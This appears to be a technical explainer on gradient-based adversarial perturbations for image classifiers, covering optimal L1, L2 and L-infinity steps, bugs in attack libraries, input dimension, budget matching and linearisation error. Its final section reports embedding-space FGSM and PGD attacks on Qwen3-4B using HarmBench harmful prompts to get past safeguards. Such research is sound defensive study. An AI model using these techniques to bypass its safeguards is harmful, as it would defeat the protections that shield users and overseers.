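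In *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Mehouachi and Jabari use this family of perturbations, changing p during training according to how concentrated the gradient is.

### Zeros, ties and targeted attacks

In the example, the gradient's fourth coordinate is 0, so the L-infinity attacker can change that coordinate of the input by any amount within the limit. Most programs leave it unchanged, because their sign function returns 0 for an input of 0. This keeps the perturbation smaller in other norms. Its L2 norm is 0.173, compared with 0.2 if the fourth coordinate also moves by 0.1. The true loss may still respond to that coordinate through its curvature, but the gradient doesn't indicate which way to move it.

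If the gradient were instead (4, −4, 1, 0), the first two coordinates would tie for the largest absolute value. Under the L1 limit, the perturbations (0.1, 0, 0, 0), (0, −0.1, 0, 0) and (0.05, −0.05, 0, 0) would then all gain 0.4, as would any other split of the budget between those coordinates with the right signs. The equal split has the smallest L2 norm, about 0.071.

If the whole gradient is zero, the L2 formula divides zero by zero. The image may be at a peak of the loss, at a low point or on a flat stretch. Rounding can also make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss zero, when a network's scores are so far apart that the computed probabilities are exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. An attacker then has to start from another point or use a different loss.

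In a targeted attack all three solutions change sign, so the L-infinity step becomes δ = −ε sign(g). CleverHans implements this in its momentum attack by negating the loss and then maximizing it as usual. With only two classes, lowering the loss for the wrong label and raising it for the right one give the same best perturbation, because the two gradients point in opposite directions. With more classes the perturbations can differ. Sign errors are easy to make here. One of Chan's slides prints the untargeted solution as η sign(−∇J), where η is the budget and J the loss, which would lower the loss as fast as possible, though the next slide has the correct sign.

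The choice of label also matters in an untargeted attack. If a user supplies no labels, the one-step attacks in CleverHans and ART use the model's own predictions. If the model already misclassifies an image, the step raises the loss for that wrong label and may change the prediction to the correct one.

### The cost of a mismatched direction

An attacker can scale any direction v to reach the boundary of the norm ball. The perturbation is then εv/‖v‖, and its gain is ε(g·v)/‖v‖. In the example, the three optimal directions give the following gains under each of the three limits.

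| Direction | L-infinity limit | L2 limit | L1 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of the gradient, (1, −1, 1, 0) | 0.7 | 0.404 | 0.233 |
| Gradient, (4, −2, 1, 0) | 0.525 | 0.458 | 0.3 |
| Largest coordinate, (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last row is constant because a vector with one nonzero coordinate has the same size in all three norms.

Scaling the gradient to fit the L-infinity ball gives (0.1, −0.05, 0.025, 0). Only the first coordinate reaches the limit, so enlarging the second and third would further increase the first-order loss. Scaling the gradient to fit the L1 ball gives about (0.057, −0.029, 0.014, 0). Three sevenths of the allowed change then goes to the second and third coordinates, where each unit of change increases the loss less than it would in the first.

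In both balls the gradient direction achieves exactly 75% of the best gain. This is no coincidence. Under an L1 limit it gains ε‖g‖₂²/‖g‖₁ out of a possible ε‖g‖_∞, and under an L-infinity limit it gains ε‖g‖₂²/‖g‖_∞ out of a possible ε‖g‖₁. Either way, the fraction that remains is

‖g‖₂² / (‖g‖₁‖g‖_∞).

The fraction equals 1 only if all nonzero coordinates of g have the same magnitude. Its minimum is 2/(1 + √d), reached when one coordinate is 1 + √d times as large as each of the others. For four coordinates this minimum is 2/3, so the running example is close to the worst case. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 coordinates, the minimum is about 0.035.

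If the coordinates of g are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the fraction has a more typical value of about 0.34 for 3,072 coordinates and 0.27 for the 150,528 coordinates of an ImageNet image. It falls slowly as the image grows, because the largest draw grows relative to a typical one.

The opposite mistake, using the sign vector under an L2 limit, costs much less. The L2 gain of any direction is ε‖g‖₂ times the cosine of its angle with the gradient. If no coordinate of g is zero, the sign vector has length √d, so the cosine is

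cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√d ‖g‖₂).

For a gradient with normally distributed coordinates, the average of |gᵢ| is √(2/π) times the standard deviation. The cosine between the gradient and its sign vector is therefore close to √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 for any large d, which is an angle of about 37 degrees. An attacker who uses the sign vector under an L2 limit loses only a fifth of the best gain, while one who uses the rescaled gradient under an L-infinity limit loses about two thirds for a CIFAR-10 image. The second loss is larger because the scale of the gradient in the L-infinity ball is set by its single largest coordinate, while the cosine depends on averages over all coordinates.

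Gradients with more extreme values have a smaller cosine. If the coordinates follow a Laplace distribution, which produces large values more often than a normal distribution with the same variance, the cosine is about 0.71.

If the sign function returns 0 for zero coordinates of the gradient, √d becomes the square root of the number of nonzero coordinates. In the example the cosine is then 7/(√3 × 4.583) ≈ 0.88, which gives the 0.404 in the table. A program that replaced the zero by 1 would use part of the L2 budget on the fourth coordinate, where the gradient is zero, and the gain would fall to 0.35.

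### What attack libraries compute

CleverHans has a function called optimize_linear that solves the linearised problem for all three norms. A copy appears in IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils*, part of a French research institute's package for adversarial training. The function takes the gradients for a batch of images, a budget and a norm. For L-infinity it returns ε times the signs, and for L2 it divides each gradient by its length before multiplying by ε. For L1 it works in four steps:

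1. It finds the largest absolute value in each image's gradient.
2. It marks every coordinate that equals this value.
3. It counts the marked coordinates and gives each an equal share of the budget, with the sign of its gradient.
4. It checks that the absolute values add up to 1 and then multiplies by ε.

This gives the maximiser (0.1, 0, 0, 0) for g = (4, −2, 1, 0), and for the tied gradient (4, −4, 1, 0) it gives (0.05, −0.05, 0, 0), which is also a maximiser.

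The function handles very small gradients less well. For an all-zero gradient, the L1 code marks every coordinate, multiplies by signs that are all zero and gets a perturbation of norm 0. This fails the check and stops the program with an error, even if every other image in the batch is fine. The L2 code avoids division by zero by keeping the sum of squares at or above 10⁻¹², but this makes the perturbation too short when the gradient is tiny but not zero. If ‖g‖₂ is 10⁻⁷, the code divides by 10⁻⁶ and returns a perturbation with only a tenth of the allowed length. The L-infinity code still returns a full-size perturbation for tiny gradients, because the sign of a tiny nonzero number is 1 or −1.

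SecML-Torch, a library for testing the security of PyTorch models, uses nearly the same L1 rule. Its *Source code for secmlt.optimization.gradient_processing* includes L1 and divides the budget equally among ties, although one error message and part of the documentation list only L2 and L-infinity. However, the code finds the largest value in the whole batch rather than in each image. For a batch of two images with gradients (4, −2, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0, 0), it returns (1, 0, 0, 0) for the first image and only zeros for the second, whose largest value is below 4. If the largest values in two images tie, each image gets half of its proper budget. The result is therefore the true L1 maximiser for a single image but usually not for a batch. TensorFlow documents a similar function, maximize_within_unit_norm, that treats each row of a batch as a separate problem.

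ART used a normalised gradient for L1 until version 1.18.0. In *L¹ FGM is wrong + extend to all p >= 1*, the user ego-thales reported that ART's one-step attack divided the gradient by its L1 norm, and showed with Hölder's inequality that putting the whole budget into one coordinate gains more. (The report gives the normalised gradient's gain for a budget of 1 as ‖g‖₂/‖g‖₁. It should be ‖g‖₂²/‖g‖₁, but the conclusion is right.) eliegoudout, in *[FIX + Enhancement] FGM and PGD*, replaced this direction with the single-coordinate maximiser and used the general formula to extend the attack to every p ≥ 1. The correction also covered ART's projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats such steps. NewReleases' *ART 1.18.0* lists the change.

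An attack that falls short of the maximum can make a model look more robust than it is, so the change matters when comparing L1 results from different versions of ART. But for images the corrected step is not always stronger. With a budget of 20, clipping the pixel to its valid range removes at least 95% of the single-coordinate step. The normalised gradient spreads the same budget over many pixels and may keep most of it.

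CleverHans has not always used the maximiser either. In an older version, the momentum attack, which accumulates gradients over several steps, divides the accumulated gradient by its L1 norm when the user selects L1. L1 results from different versions may therefore not be comparable either. Croce and Hein noted in 2021 that PGD had standard versions for L2 and L-infinity but not for L1.

The Foolbox documentation lists one-step gradient attacks for L2 and L-infinity but none for L1. Its L1 attacks include versions of the Brendel & Bethge attack and the fast minimum-norm attack, which search for a small perturbation that changes the label instead of maximising the gain within a fixed budget. An earlier version of Foolbox also had an iterative L1 attack. It is described as aiming to minimise the L1 distance, but the summary does not specify whether each step uses the maximiser or a normalised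 gradient.

Users can check any of these libraries by passing the running example to the function that computes the step. With ε = 0.1 and an L1 limit, the dot product of g with the returned step should be 0.4. A value of 0.3 means the code uses the normalised gradient. Repeating the check with two different gradients in one batch would also expose an error like the one in SecML-Torch.

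## Comparing the three norms: dimension, budget and appearance

An ImageNet image has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image, so under the same L-infinity limit an attacker can make 49 times as many small changes, and their effects add up. Any comparison of norms therefore depends on image size. It also depends on the budgets, because the same number can be a strict limit under one norm and a loose one under another.

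### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect of dimension with a linear model w·x. If the n weights have an average magnitude of m, an attacker who moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. This is the gain ε‖w‖₁, since ‖w‖₁ = mn. As n grows, the L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at ε, but the gain grows in proportion to n. For a fixed m, going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet would multiply the gain by 49.

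In practice m does not stay fixed. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that a layer's typical weights get smaller as its number of inputs grows. They illustrate this with a single neuron connected to all d input coordinates. Its output is a sum of d terms, so weights of a constant size would make the output grow with d. To prevent this, the usual initialisation draws the weights with a mean of zero and a variance of 1/d, which gives them a typical size of 1/√d. The attacker's gain is then about

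ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet therefore multiplies the gain by 7, which is still a large effect. If the weights follow a normal distribution, a budget of 8/255 gives a gain of about 1.4 on a CIFAR-10 image and 9.7 on an ImageNet image. The neuron's output on the clean image has a typical size of at most 1.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same growth for deep networks of ReLU units, including convolutional ones, at the start of training. They assume that:

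- each ReLU sets half of its inputs to zero, independently of the weights;
- the neurons form layers, and no path from input to output passes through a layer twice;
- each weight has a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs;
- weights in different layers are independent, and two weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated;
- every input coordinate connects to the output through the same pattern of layer sizes (convolutional networks satisfy this except near the image's edges).

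To prove this, suppose that layers of n₁ and n₂ neurons lie between the d inputs and an output score. Each input reaches the score by n₁n₂ paths, and the derivative of the score with respect to that input is the sum, over all active paths, of the product of the weights along the path. Different paths are uncorrelated, so the mean square of this sum is the sum of the paths' mean squares. Each connection into a neuron with k inputs multiplies a path's mean square by 2/k for the weight and by 1/2 for the chance that the ReLU is active, which gives a factor of 1/k. Each path therefore has a mean square of 1/(dn₁n₂), and adding up the n₁n₂ paths gives the derivative a mean square of 1/d.

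The layer sizes cancel, so each derivative has a typical size of 1/√d regardless of the network's depth and width. The L2 norm of the gradient therefore does not depend on d, and its L1 norm grows like √d.

The theorem does not cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections break the assumption about variances. Average pooling breaks it too. It replaces a block of k values with their mean, so each value gets a weight of 1/k, much smaller than 1/√k, and this shrinks the gradient. In theory, a network that reduces each channel to one value by average pooling alone loses the dependence on d completely. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 networks of each type on CIFAR-10 and found that those with average pooling were more robust than those with strided convolutions or max pooling, though by less than the theory predicts. After training, the gradients of the networks with average pooling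 were about ten times as large as before.

### Experiments on image size

Training makes weights depend on each other, which violates the theorem's assumptions. To test whether its conclusion still holds, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. This multiplies d by up to 64 without adding information. For each size, they trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters, using adversarial training at several strengths.

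With weak adversarial training or none, the average L1 norm of the gradient on test images still grew linearly with √d, and the networks became easier to attack. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on image size. Stronger adversarial training slowed the growth and stopped it at a training budget of about 0.0001 of the pixel range. Accuracy began to fall at about the same budget.

The attack that measured vulnerability could change each value by only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fortieth of 8/255, so the experiment supports the √d rule for very small perturbations, where the linear approximation is most reliable. The growth with d appeared only on new images. On the training images, the gradient norms fell during training and stopped depending on d.

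Copying pixels is an artificial way to raise d, so the same team also shrank about 80,000 ImageNet photographs from their 256-pixel versions. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way. However, adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness better at full size than on the shrunken images, so reducing resolution is not a good substitute for adversarial training.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 192 networks, using three sets of images at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, four architectures and four training regimes, three of which included a defence. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per coordinate that an L2 attack needed to succeed on 90% of the images. From the smallest to the largest image size, this fell about 6-fold for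 the most robust models on food photographs, and more than 20-fold on the task of identifying which AI generator had made an image.

By the theorem, if the L2 norm of the gradient does not depend on d, the attacker needs a perturbation of the same L2 norm at every image size. The mean squared change should then fall as 1/d, or roughly 39-fold in this experiment. Larger images were easier to attack in nearly every case, but the size of the fall varied widely with the task. For an undefended ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, it was about 8-fold on the food task and 130-fold on the generator task.

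The cause is also in dispute. According to several theorems, the effect of dimension comes from the data, because most points of a class that spreads widely through a high-dimensional space lie close to its boundary. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy a rapidly shrinking share of the space as resolution grows, which makes the bound they checked from one of these theorems meaningless. They do not settle whether the main cause is geometry and data or network design.

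### Why random noise does so little

An attacker who ignores the gradient gets almost none of this growth. If each coordinate moves by +ε or −ε independently at random, the expected linear gain is zero, because each gᵢδᵢ is as likely to be negative as positive. The gain's standard deviation is ε‖g‖₂, whereas the sign perturbation, which has the same L-infinity norm, always gains ε‖g‖₁.

For a gradient with 3,072 independent standard Gaussian coordinates and ε = 8/255, the noise typically changes the loss by about 1.7 in either direction, while the sign perturbation raises it by 77. Under the theorem's assumptions, ‖g‖₂ does not depend on d, so the effect of noise stays the same as the image grows. The attacker's advantage over noise therefore grows like √d.

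The same factor appears in the size of the noise needed to change a label. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, to change a linear classifier's label, random noise needs an L2 norm about √d times that of the smallest adversarial perturbation. A random direction has a cosine of only about 1/√d with the gradient, so the noise must be about √d times as long to move the input the same distance towards the boundary.

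Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the comparison to curved decision boundaries and to a case between random noise and a full attack, where the attacker can choose any perturbation within a random subspace. For a linear classifier with d input dimensions and a subspace of m dimensions, the gradient's projection onto the subspace has length about √(m/d)‖g‖₂, so the attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the best unrestricted one. Even a small subspace helps the attacker a lot. When d = 3,072, the factor falls from about 55 for a single random direction to about 10 for a subspace of 30 dimensions.

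Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, covered every Lp norm. They drew noise uniformly from an Lp ball and asked how large the ball must be before a fixed small share of draws changes the label. Relative to the smallest adversarial perturbation in the same norm, the answer for a linear classifier with weights w is, up to a constant,

d^(1/p) ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂.

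For p = 2 this ratio is exactly √d. If w points in a random direction, the ratio is of order √d for every p above 1 and about √(2d ln d) for p = 1. If the classifier uses only one coordinate, the ratio for L-infinity is 1 whatever the dimension, because changes to the other coordinates have no effect, whether they come from noise or an attack.

An estimate based on this result closely matched measurements on a linear digit classifier and on VGG-19, a deep ImageNet network, across the norms tested. VGG-19 also kept the same label for most images after heavy quantisation, for example to 3 bits, even though this visibly distorts a photograph.

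Training on random noise also gives little protection, because noise rarely points in a damaging direction. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST in the ordinary way, the sign perturbation caused an error rate of 89.4%. The rate was 86.2% after training with a random +ε or −ε added to every pixel, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly from the interval between −ε and ε. Training on the sign perturbations themselves reduced it to 17.9%.

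### Matching budgets across norms

For any perturbation of d coordinates,

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ and ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d ‖δ‖_∞.

The L1, L2 and L-infinity norms of a perturbation δ are equal if δ has only one nonzero coordinate. If all d coordinates have the same magnitude, then ‖δ‖₁ = √d‖δ‖₂ = d‖δ‖∞. For example, a perturbation that changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 has an L-infinity norm of 0.01, an L2 norm of 0.55 and an L1 norm of 30.7.

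The inequalities also apply to the gradient, so at equal ε the L-infinity attacker always gains at least as much as the L2 attacker, who gains at least as much as the L1 attacker. The gains of 0.7, 0.458 and 0.4 in the running example follow this order, but they don't show which kind of attack is more dangerous, because the L-infinity attacker has a larger ball.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues match budgets by the typical change per coordinate. If every coordinate changes by ε_∞, the Lp norm is d^(1/p) times as large, which suggests the rule

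ε_p = ε_∞ d^(1/p).

For CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein give the customary budgets as 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The L2 and L1 budgets are far below the values that match 8/255.

| Norm | Customary budget | Budget matched to 8/255 | Customary budget spread evenly, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 0.031 | 8 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 1.74 | 2.3 |
| L1 | 12 | 96 | 1 |

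The matched budgets are larger than the customary ones because the matching rule assumes the perturbation is spread evenly over all coordinates, whereas an attacker can concentrate it in a few. The matched L1 budget of 96 is enough to turn 32 pixels from black to white in all three channels, while the customary budget of 12 is enough to turn four. At the customary values, none of the three balls contains another. For example, the L2 attacker can change one coordinate by 0.5, far more than the L-infinity limit of 8/255, but can change only 254 of the 3,072 coordinates by that limit.

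The rule also shows how to adjust a budget to image size. Keeping the same average change per coordinate on an ImageNet image would require raising the L2 budget from 0.5 to 3.5 and the L1 budget from 12 to 588. The L-infinity budget would stay the same.

With matched budgets, the gain grows with dimension at nearly the same rate under every norm. If the gradient's coordinates have a typical magnitude m, then ‖g‖_q is about d^(1/q)m. Multiplying this by the matched budget, ε_∞d^(1/p), gives a gain of about ε_∞dm for any p, because 1/p + 1/q = 1. If m is around 1/√d, the gain is about ε_∞√d. L1 is a partial exception because its gain depends on the largest coordinate, which adds a factor of about √(2 ln d) for a random gradient.

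Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found some support for the rule in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Networks trained against L2 and L-infinity perturbations had almost the same gradient norms and vulnerability when their training budgets matched. They did not report this comparison for L1. They also argue in an appendix that the rule keeps the ratio between the L2 norms of the image and the perturbation constant. This is true for L2 and L-infinity but not for L1, because the optimal L1 perturbation puts its whole budget into one coordinate. With an L1 budget of 96, the perturbation's L2 norm is also 96, about 55 times the matched L2 budget.

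### Linear gains at the customary budgets

Since the budgets and the dual norms pull in opposite directions, only a calculation shows which attacker gains most. Take a CIFAR-10 gradient with independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The average magnitude is 0.80, so ‖g‖₁ is about 2,451. The L2 norm is about √3072 ≈ 55.4, and the largest of the 3,072 magnitudes is typically about 3.7. The gains are then

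- L-infinity: 0.0314 × 2,451 ≈ 77
- L2: 0.5 × 55.4 ≈ 28
- L1: 12 × 3.7 ≈ 44.

With matched budgets, L-infinity would drop from first to last, gaining about 77, compared with 96 for L2 and 356 for L1.

The ranking also depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the coordinates. In the next table, the gradient's L2 norm is fixed at 55.4, so the L2 gain stays the same and only the spread varies.

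| Input gradient | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 coordinates equal in magnitude | 96 | 28 | 12 |
| Gaussian coordinates | 77 | 28 | 44 |
| Laplace coordinates | 68 | 28 | 71 |
| 100 equal coordinates, the rest zero | 17 | 28 | 67 |
| One nonzero coordinate | 1.7 | 28 | 665 |

Concentrating the gradient in fewer coordinates helps the L1 attacker and hurts the L-infinity attacker, who can change each coordinate by at most 8/255. Switching from Gaussian to Laplace coordinates, which makes large values more common, is enough to give L1 the largest gain. If k gradient coordinates have equal magnitude and the rest are zero, L-infinity gains more than L2 once k exceeds 254, and more than L1 once k exceeds 382.

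The L1 column overstates what an attacker can achieve on real images, because no coordinate can move by more than 1 and the attacker must spread a budget of 12 over at least 12 coordinates. The usual budgets therefore do not make the three attacks equally strong, and comparing a model's robust accuracy under the three norms does not directly show which kind of change it handles best.

### What the perturbations look like

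The sign perturbation changes the whole image, including plain backgrounds. Wherever the gradient is nonzero, each of a pixel's three colour values moves up or down by exactly ε, so the pixel shifts in one of eight colour directions. This produces a dense, uniformly strong grainy pattern.

The L2 perturbation is largest where the loss is most sensitive and smaller elsewhere. With a budget of 0.5 and the Gaussian gradient above, a typical colour value moves by 2.3 steps and the most affected one by about 8.5. The L1 perturbation changes a single value in the linear solution, while practical L1 attacks strongly change scattered pixels. Franceschi and colleagues show the same progression on VGG-19, where perturbations cover all pixels as p grows and only a few as p approaches 1.

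People may notice a few bright dots more easily than a faint haze, so a sparse perturbation is not necessarily harder to see. Many papers on imperceptible attacks therefore aim for sparsity or smoothness. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) measures how both depend on p between 1 and 2. The solution to the linearized problem changes quickly in this range. A coordinate whose gradient is half the largest gets half the largest change at p = 2, but only a tenth of it at p = 1.3.

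The experiments covered nine image classifiers: five convolutional networks (three ResNets and two VGGs) and four transformers (two ViTs and two Swin models). The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a collection of flower photographs and one of German traffic signs. Each model was attacked after normal and after adversarial training. The budget was set separately for each model, dataset and p, so that accuracy fell to one third of its value on clean images. This made the attacks comparable by the damage they did, without matching budgets by formula.

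To measure sparsity they used two indices that ask how unequal the changes are, instead of counting the nonzero ones. The Hoyer measure is

(√d − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√d − 1),

which is 0 if all coordinates change equally and 1 if only one changes. The Gini index, which economists use for incomes, treats the size of each change as an income. For the best perturbations in the running example, the Hoyer measure is 0.27 under L-infinity, 0.47 under L2 and 1 under L1, and the Gini index is 0.25, 0.46 and 0.75.

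The three smoothness measures were new. Two of them smooth the perturbation at increasing strengths and record how much it changes, since a smooth pattern changes little. One uses a Gaussian blur and the other uses a filter that removes fine detail. The third predicts each pixel by extending the local slope from its neighbours and adds up the errors.

Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4, while sparsity fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. To find the best compromise, Duhme and colleagues rescaled each of the five measures to run from 0 to 1 and chose the p that maximised the lowest of the five scores. The best p was mostly between 1.3 and 1.5. It was close to 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually higher and more variable for transformers.

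An intermediate p will almost certainly score best under this method, because if one measure is lowest near p = 1 and another at p = 2, each end of the range scores 0 on one of them. The location of the best values is more informative, and it is similar across quite different convolutional networks. However, it describes a balance between two numerical properties, and the study did not survey people about which perturbations they noticed.

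The choice of algorithm also affected the results. Duhme and colleagues used Croce and Hein's L1 attack for p = 1 and a Frank–Wolfe attack, which repeatedly moves part of the way towards the best linear perturbation, for larger values. On most models the L1 attack changed more pixels than the Frank–Wolfe attack did at p = 1.01, although the two norms are nearly identical. Duhme and colleagues cite this difference as the main reason why sparsity peaked near p = 1.3 instead of p = 1. It cannot be the whole explanation, because on adversarially trained models the Frank–Wolfe attack itself produced higher sparsity at p = 1.3 than at p = 1.01. On those models, attacks with p close to 1 had to change almost the entire image to reach the target accuracy.

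## How accurate the linear approximation is

The formulas for the best perturbation are exactly optimal for the linearised loss of any model. They are also exactly optimal for the real loss of a linear classifier with two classes. For other models they are usually only approximately optimal for the real loss, and how close they come depends on how much the gradient changes inside the norm ball. On deep networks, a single step often misses damaging perturbations that a longer search finds.

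### Logistic regression, where one step is enough

Binary logistic regression computes a score s = w·x + b and predicts the class from its sign. For a label y of +1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)), which falls steadily as ys grows. As with other two-class linear classifiers, the attacker therefore only has to lower ys as far as possible. Under an L-infinity limit, the best choice is δ = −yε sign(w), which is also what FGSM computes. The loss then becomes

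log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − ys)),

and no other perturbation in the ball gives a higher one, however large ε is. (The version that Goodfellow and colleagues print also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is right only for y = 1.) The L1 and L2 formulas are exact for the same reason.

The linear gain can still be far from the true rise in loss. If ys = 2 and ε‖w‖₁ = 4, the linear gain is 0.48, because the loss at the original image rises by only 0.119 per unit decrease in ys. The actual rise is 2, because the loss gets steeper as ys falls. This error doesn't harm the attack, which only requires the approximation to rank perturbations correctly.

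Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of them after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25.

With three or more classes, the step is no longer always optimal, because the gradient averages the effects on all the wrong classes. Suppose two wrong classes, A and B, have equal scores, measured relative to the correct class. Raising the first coordinate by 1 adds 3 to A's score and subtracts 2 from B's. Raising the second by 1 adds 1 to A's score and 3 to B's. The gradient is positive in both coordinates, so with ε = 1 the sign step raises both, adding 4 to A's score and 1 to B's. Lowering the first coordinate and raising the second would add 5 to B's score and cause a higher loss.

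In practice the step still works well on linear models. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) used it in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* on a linear classifier for all ten MNIST digits. Accuracy fell from 92.68% to 85.56% at ε = 0.01, to 16.62% at 0.05 and to 0.44% at 0.1.

### A bound on the shortfall

For a smooth loss, curvature limits the error of the linear approximation, and therefore how far an attacker who relies on it can fall short of the highest achievable loss. Let β be the largest magnitude of the loss's second derivative along any direction of unit Euclidean length, anywhere in the ball. By Taylor's theorem, the true loss at x + δ differs from the linear approximation by at most β‖δ‖₂²/2. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) derives the upper bound on the loss from the largest eigenvalue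 of the matrix of second derivatives, but applies it to changes in the network's scores instead of its input.

Let r be the Euclidean length of the longest perturbation in the ball, δ* the perturbation with the highest true loss and δ̂ the linear maximiser. Then

L(x + δ*) ≤ L(x) + g·δ* + βr²/2
≤ L(x) + g·δ̂ + βr²/2
≤ L(x + δ̂) + βr².

The first and third steps use Taylor's theorem, and the second holds because no allowed perturbation increases the linear approximation more than δ̂ does. The loss at δ̂ is therefore at most βr² below the true maximum.

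The L1 and L2 balls both have r = ε, so the shortfall is at most βε². The corners of the L-infinity ball are √d ε from the centre, which raises the bound to βdε². For equal ε, the sign step therefore has the weakest guarantee, with a bound d times as large, or 3,072 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

This factor reflects the size of the L-infinity ball. If the L2 budget is √d times the L-infinity budget, as in the matching rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, r is the same for both norms. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, r² is about 3.0 for L-infinity and 0.25 for L2. For L1 it is 144, or at most 12 if no coordinate can move by more than 1, so the L1 guarantee is the weakest at these budgets.

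No smaller multiple of βr² would work for every loss. An example is a saddle, where the loss curves upwards along one coordinate and downwards along another, with a very small gradient along the second. The L2 step follows the gradient and lowers the loss by about βε²/2, while a step of the same length along the first coordinate would raise it by βε²/2, a difference of about βε².

The bound does not strictly apply to ReLU networks, because their gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, but a similar argument works without second derivatives. If the gradient everywhere in the ball differs from g by at most Δ in the dual norm, the linear approximation is off by at most Δε, and the formula's perturbation gives a loss at most 2Δε below the true maximum in the ball.

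Between those jumps, a ReLU network's scores are linear functions of the input, so the loss's curvature comes only from the cross-entropy. You and Lee show that the cross-entropy's curvature with respect to the scores is at most 1/2. Within one linear region, the loss's curvature with respect to the input is therefore at most half the square of the fastest rate at which the scores can change with the input. If small input changes can change the scores sharply, the loss can be highly curved even inside a single region.

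### A step that overshoots

To see what curvature does, take the running example, with g = (4, −2, 1, 0) and ε = 0.1, and suppose that the true rise in loss is

4δ₁ − 2δ₂ + δ₃ − 70δ₁².

The gradient at the original input is the same as before, but raising the first coordinate now helps only up to a point. The sign step (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0) has a linear gain of 0.7, but the curved term cancels all of it. Half that step gains 0.35 − 0.175 = 0.175. The best perturbation in the L-infinity ball gains 0.357 by raising the first coordinate by only 0.029 and moving the next two by the full 0.1.

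| Limit | Linear gain | True rise, full step | True rise, half step | Largest true rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.7 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.357 |
| L2 | 0.458 | −0.075 | 0.096 | 0.273 |
| L1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.025 | 0.214 |

The full L2 and L1 steps lower the loss instead of raising it. The L1 step does worst because it puts its whole budget into the only coordinate along which the loss curves. The best L1 perturbation, about (0.014, −0.086, 0, 0), puts most of the budget into the second coordinate and some into the first, so the single-coordinate solution is optimal for the linearised problem but not for the actual loss.

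The bound is loose here. With β = 140 and r² = 0.04, it allows a shortfall of up to 5.6 for the sign step, but the actual shortfall is 0.357. The gap arises because the bound allows for the possibility that every direction could curve as strongly as the first coordinate does.

An attacker who recomputes the gradient after a short step would see that changing the first coordinate further no longer helps. Multi-step attacks such as PGD recompute the gradient this way.

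### One step compared with many

Early results show that a single linear step can make a nonlinear network misclassify most images, but not how close the step comes to the worst case. In 2014, besides the error rates of 99.9% and 89.4% on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues reported an error rate of 87.15% for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1. (They had rescaled the images, so this ε was about a fifth of a standard deviation of the pixel values.) The network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

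In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.06. Its accuracy was 94.98% on clean images, 18.72% under single-step FGSM and zero under multi-step PGD. So for almost a fifth of the images, an adversarial example existed within the budget but FGSM missed it.

Larger budgets help the single step less than the linear formula predicts. Korotkova and Katrutsa attacked a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, and FGSM reduced its accuracy from 94.37% to 50.72% at ε = 8/255. Increasing the budget eightfold multiplies the linear gain by eight, but 20.9% of the images still kept their correct label. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares FGSM with seven-step PGD on fine-tuned models. As ε grows, the two perturbations point in less similar directions and FGSM gets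 weaker relative to PGD, as one would expect if the approximation error grows faster than the gain.

The gap also appears in language models. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) perturbed embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt's words inside the model. The prompts came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing safeguards. The table gives the share of successful attacks.

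| Model | FGSM | PGD, 2 steps | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 16.5% | 32.4% | 35.6% |
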